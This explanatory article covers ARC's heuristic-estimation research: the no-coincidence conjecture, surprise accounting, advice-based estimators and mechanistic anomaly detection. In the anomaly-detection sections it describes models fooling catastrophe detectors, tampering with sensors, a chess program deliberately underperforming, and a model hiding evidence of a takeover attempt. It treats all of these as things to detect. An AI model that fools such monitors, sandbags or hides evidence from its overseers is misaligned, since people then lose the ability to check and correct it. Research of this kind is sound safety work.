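A more practical worry is that nobody has worked out what form the advice should take. A tracked set of cumulants is one candidate, and it works for parity, but the conjecture allows advice of any form. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure and how to describe it, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

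### What would refute it

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every efficient verifier either accepts more than 1% of random circuits or misses some circuit with property $P$, which can be a different circuit for each verifier. One commenter argued that no counterexample could ever be proven, because the proof that a family of circuits has property $P$ could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only proofs that exhibit the circuits. A proof could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying it.

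Refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property $P$ has a short proof that it has the property, so a verifier that checks these proofs would satisfy the conjecture.

Hiding the structure with cryptography isn't enough to give a counterexample. Suppose an efficient program turns random bits into scrambled circuits with property $P$. The bits used to produce a circuit can serve as its advice, and the verifier can rerun the program on them and check that it produces the same circuit. The verifier accepts only circuits with property $P$, so it accepts almost no random ones. A counterexample would need circuits that no short recipe of this kind produces.

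Formulas with no solution are a possible source, because many of them may have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable. The center describes a reversible circuit that negates its last $n$ bits whenever a given formula is false for the first $n$, so the circuit has property $P$ exactly when the formula has no solution. (The post has "satisfiable" where this construction requires "unsatisfiable".) But a verifier could accept every circuit with this layout, since random circuits almost never have it. To defeat the verifier, someone would have to disguise the layout so well that no advice could help the verifier detect it.

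The conjecture could also fail to capture the idea behind it. Hilton says the center would have to abandon the conjecture if property $P$ turned out not to be rare. The center also says that a clever verifier based on sampling might satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, and that it would then want to revise the statement. If the conjecture is false for a more interesting reason, the center says it may lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanation it seeks, and change its research direction.

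Proving the conjecture would show that good advice exists, but not how to find it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that finding explanations requires deciding how to divide limited resources among the parts of a model's behavior, and that nobody knows how to do this.

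## Tracked correlations as an explanation of behavior

Christiano and colleagues call a tracked set an argument because the estimate follows from the relationships it lists. If removing a group of variables from the list changes the estimate, that group is part of the reason for it. A Monte Carlo average can't be broken down this way. Even if 1,000 random inputs to a circuit all give a 1, we don't learn which gates are responsible, or which ones an engineer could change while keeping the output at 1.

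Christiano and colleagues describe the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation as one of direction, because sampling works backward from observed outputs to a cause that nobody has identified. This difference doesn't depend on randomness. A sampling program that chose its test inputs by a fixed pseudorandom rule would be deterministic, but its average would explain no more than before. A mechanistic estimator can also pick at random which parts of a computation to examine, as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out in *A Mike's-Eye View*, as long as it doesn't assume that the unexamined parts behave like the examined ones.

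### Two sensors that agree

Suppose a neural network predicts the readings $X$ and $Y$ of two sensors that measure an object's position. Inside the network, $P$ is the predicted position. $T$ is normally 0, but it is 1 when the network predicts that someone will tamper with the sensors and feed both of them the same false signal $F$. The predicted readings are

$$X=(1-T)P+TF+A,\qquad Y=(1-T)P+TF+B,$$

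where $P$ and $F$ have mean 0 and variance 1, $A$ and $B$ are errors with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and all four are independent.

During training $T$ is always 0, and the covariance of the readings is 1. A chain of three pairs explains it:

$$(P,P)\;\to\;(X,P)\;\to\;(X,Y).$$

On a new set of inputs, $T$ is always 1. The covariance is again 1, so comparing the readings does not reveal any change. But the tracked chain runs through $P$, and neither reading depends on $P$ any more.

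| | Normal inputs | Tampered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of $X$ and $Y$ | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of $X$ and $P$ | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of $X$ and $Y$ predicted by the tracked terms | 1 | 0 |

A covariance describes many inputs, so to judge a single one, an analyst can instead compare the product of the two readings with $P^2$. On a normal input with $P=2$ and readings of 2.1 and 1.9, the product is 3.99 and $P^2$ is 4. On a tampered input with $P=0$ and two readings of 2, the product is 4 and $P^2$ is 0. The analyst doesn't need to know where the object really is, because $P$ is a value inside the network.

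The mismatch shows only that something other than $P$ made the readings agree, and the cause could be harmless. If a technician had shifted both sensors by the same amount, the product would also differ from $P^2$.

If 1% of the training inputs were tampered with ($T=1$), the position would account for 0.99 of the covariance and the false signal for the other 0.01. An explanation of the full covariance would have to include the false signal, so tampered inputs would fit the explanation.

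### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to explain why a model shows some behavior in training, then flag new inputs on which the same behavior has a different cause. This is one possible way to elicit latent knowledge, which is what a model has worked out but doesn't report. The sensor network predicts the same readings whether or not it predicts tampering, but the mechanism behind the prediction shows which case it is. The same applies to the earlier example of a smiling face on a hacked camera.

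In *Competing with sampling*, ARC outlines how developers could use such a method in training. They would start with a detector that outputs 1 when a model's action looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A capable model might learn to fool it, so they would take further steps:

1. Make the detector robust enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately trying to.
2. Find a mechanistic explanation of why the detector usually outputs 0 in training.
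3. Build a second detector that outputs 1 when the first outputs 0 for an unusual reason.
4. Train the model to make it rare for either detector to output 1, while searching for input distributions on which this happens often.

It is hard to define what counts as an unusual reason. The sensor network has two clearly separate mechanisms, but in a large network the computation differs slightly on every input. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on the back burner" at ARC.

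An estimator could also reveal indirectly what a program is trying to do. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) considers a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The program's chance of winning depends on the mechanism that makes it try, so the estimated chance should fall in games where that mechanism is inactive, even though no output of the estimator says explicitly that the program isn't trying. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong should rise when a model starts trying to take over. This wouldn't work if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation. Christiano thinks ARC would then have to ask about the causes of what people observe, which it hasn't worked out how to do.

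### Scoring an explanation

A long enough list can account for almost anything, so a score has to penalize length. Christiano and colleagues suggest

$$\log_2\widetilde{\mathbb E}(\varphi,\pi)-|\pi|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the fact to be explained, $\pi$ is the argument, $|\pi|$ is its length in bits, and $\widetilde{\mathbb E}(\varphi,\pi)$ is the probability that the estimator gives $\varphi$ in light of the argument. ARC has since called this kind of calculation surprise accounting. It adds the surprise that remains after the explanation to the surprise in the explanation itself, and a lower total is better.

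For example, suppose a circuit with 10 input bits always outputs 1. If we treat its outputs on the 1,024 possible inputs as fair coin flips, the probability of this is $2^{-1024}$, which is 1,024 bits of surprise. Checking every input proves the fact, but it takes 1,024 steps that each seem to work out by coincidence, so the total surprise is no lower. An argument that the circuit computes "$a$ OR NOT $a$" might take 20 bits and leave no surprise. For $n$ input bits, treating the outputs as coin flips gives a starting probability of $2^{-2^n}$, but the 2022 paper gives it as $2^{-n}$. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their exact formula is right, because some steps of an argument are not surprising.

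We can score the sensor explanation the same way. The readings have a correlation of 0.8. If they are jointly Gaussian, accounting for this correlation reduces the surprise by an average of 0.74 bits per pair of readings. In a network with 1,000 variables, naming one pair of variables takes about 19 bits, so naming the chain of three pairs takes about 57. After about 77 pairs of readings, the explanation has saved as many bits as it takes to state.

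But we could get a better score by measuring the covariance and writing it down. Naming the pair $(X,Y)$ and giving its covariance to three digits takes only about 29 bits. This explains nothing, and it fits the tampered inputs just as well. We can't do this with a tracked set, because it contains no numbers and the estimator has to compute every covariance from the wiring.

### The matching sampling principle

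ARC now allows advice in any form, so it has to prevent the advice from containing the answer. It does this by giving the network two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The estimator has to find the network's average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. The advice can't depend on $c$, and if $c$ has 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ averages, far too many for the advice to list.

The matching sampling principle says that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does as well as sampling, if it has suitable advice about the particular network's structure. Compared with $N$ random runs of the network, the estimator must meet these conditions:

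- It takes at most a constant multiple of the time.
- Its mean squared error is no larger, on average over contexts.
- Its advice is at most a constant multiple of the size of the network's parameters.

ARC thinks short advice is enough because a network with much more structure than its size allows would be an outrageous coincidence.

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while mean propagation gives 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a difference this large can't be due to chance, so the circuit must have some structure that explains it. For example, several gates might reuse the same inputs, and the advice could list the correlations to track. Or perhaps only 10 of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice would list those 10 bits, and the estimator could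 run the circuit on every setting of them to get the exact average.

If the estimator had time for only 512 runs, it would check half of the settings and count each of the others as 1/2. Its mean squared error would be about a quarter of the error from sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling in general, although it hopes to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

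The methods for random networks and random products use no advice, so their results support only part of this principle. ARC has only partial results for trained networks, where advice should matter most.

### Finding the advice during training

Advice is useful only if someone can find it. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run. The explaining algorithm runs alongside training and adds to the advice whenever the network gains new structure. If it takes exactly as long as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

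Developers would watch the training because the finished weights might be as hard to decipher as the scrambled programs described earlier. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes a plan in which developers would turn the structure they observe during training into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC has studied this for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. The advice instead consists of the Hermite coefficients of the function the network computes just before its last activation. These coefficients are sums over the hidden neurons, weighted by the output weights, so an explaining algorithm can update them after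 each training step. The estimator then has to calculate the output's cumulants from the coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. In 2025 ARC could approximate this sum only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

For other networks, the advice might be a short program that reconstructs the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed describe the network completely, but a program that reconstructs the weights from them has to repeat the whole training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

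The estimator also needs a description of the inputs, and nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights what people will ask it. ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples, as long as its analysis of the model is mechanistic. ARC treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model, unlike the outside world, to look good to its developers.

### Cherry-picked arguments

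An earlier example showed that a valid argument can make an estimate worse by chance, but someone who chooses which arguments to include can make it much worse. Suppose 100 variables each have variance 1, and the covariance of each pair is either $0.04$ or $-0.04$, in a random pattern with equal numbers of each. The variance of their sum is 100. Even if every covariance they track is correct, someone who tracks only the 2,475 positive ones will get an estimate of 298, and someone who tracks only the negative ones will get $-98$.

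Letting two sides argue doesn't always help. Appendix E of the 2022 paper considers sums such as

$$S=\sum_{x=1}^\infty\frac{f(x)}{x^{2/3}},$$

where each $f(x)$ is 2 with probability 1/3 and $-1$ otherwise. This sum has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.7. Two debaters take turns to reveal terms. One reveals only terms with $f(x)=2$ and the other only terms with $f(x)=-1$, and both start with the smallest $x$. After 1,000 terms each, the estimate is typically about 5.5. After a million each, it is about 59, and it grows without limit. The first debater has an advantage because each of their terms has a larger effect.

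Christiano and colleagues still consider such an estimator reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to skew its estimates. Correcting for selection would require knowing how someone chose the arguments, and the estimator is given only the arguments. The problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities. If it affected all quantities, they say, it would call the whole project into question.

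ARC doesn't require the estimator to check its advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is high by luck. An explaining algorithm with access to the search can include this in its advice, but it has no short proof, so the estimator has to use the advice unchecked. Checking it could multiply the running time by the size of the network. Anyone who used the estimate would therefore have to trust the algorithm that produced the advice.

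### Barriers to accuracy

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a general test of whether an estimator is reasonable. Their principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the earlier sum of 20 digits, the first estimate is 90. Before anyone calculates the first digit, the estimator's best guess of its next estimate should also be 90. But a programmer could make an estimator pass this test by adding a special rule for questions about its own answers.

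They therefore tried a test based on a known distribution of problems. An estimate $f(Y)$ is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

$$\mathbb E[(Y-f(Y))\,X]=0,$$

where the average is over problems $Y$. If this fails, adding some multiple of $X$ to the estimate would reduce its mean squared error. For example, let $Y=2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate $3c_2$ is right on average, but its error is $2c_1$, so it isn't accurate with respect to $c_1$.

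They tried to meet this standard on two problems: estimating the average product of jointly Gaussian variables and estimating the permanent of a matrix. For the first, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a small and simple collection of predictors, and they conjecture that every accurate estimator is too hard to compute. For the permanent, linear regression with three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural formula avoids this but isn't accurate.

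They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed. The results concern exact accuracy, so they don't rule out useful estimates. For the Gaussian problem, approximately accurate estimates are easy to compute under certain assumptions about the predictors. But nobody yet has a satisfactory general standard for deciding which estimators to trust.

### Can anyone find and store the explanation?

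Even a sound explanation may be too long. A layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each has 100 million weights. Advice with that many numbers could list all 50 million of the layer's covariances, but only about one in 1,700 of its roughly 170 billion third-order cumulants.

Finding the right correlations to track may be harder, as David Matolcsi argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that his essay predates much of the current agenda. The current agenda gives the explaining algorithm about as much time to search as training took, but it doesn't say how to divide that time among the parts of a model's behavior, which was the problem Matolcsi raised.

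*Returning to ARC* separates two bets behind the program. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. Mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. A heuristic argument for this starts from the fact that the squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, but Christiano and colleagues believe mathematicians took many decades to recognize this argument.

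That delay matters for the second bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and expects that if the program fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the small trained networks in its AlgZoo collection, one of which has only 432 parameters. A commenter claims to have calculated that network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private.

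Another commenter doubts that a complete explanation would be enough to judge whether a model is safe. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent depending on what the person wanted, and the model's computation may not contain that information. The sensor example avoids this problem because we decided in advance that the readings should depend on the object's position. The tracked set shows whether they do, but someone still has to choose which dependence matters.
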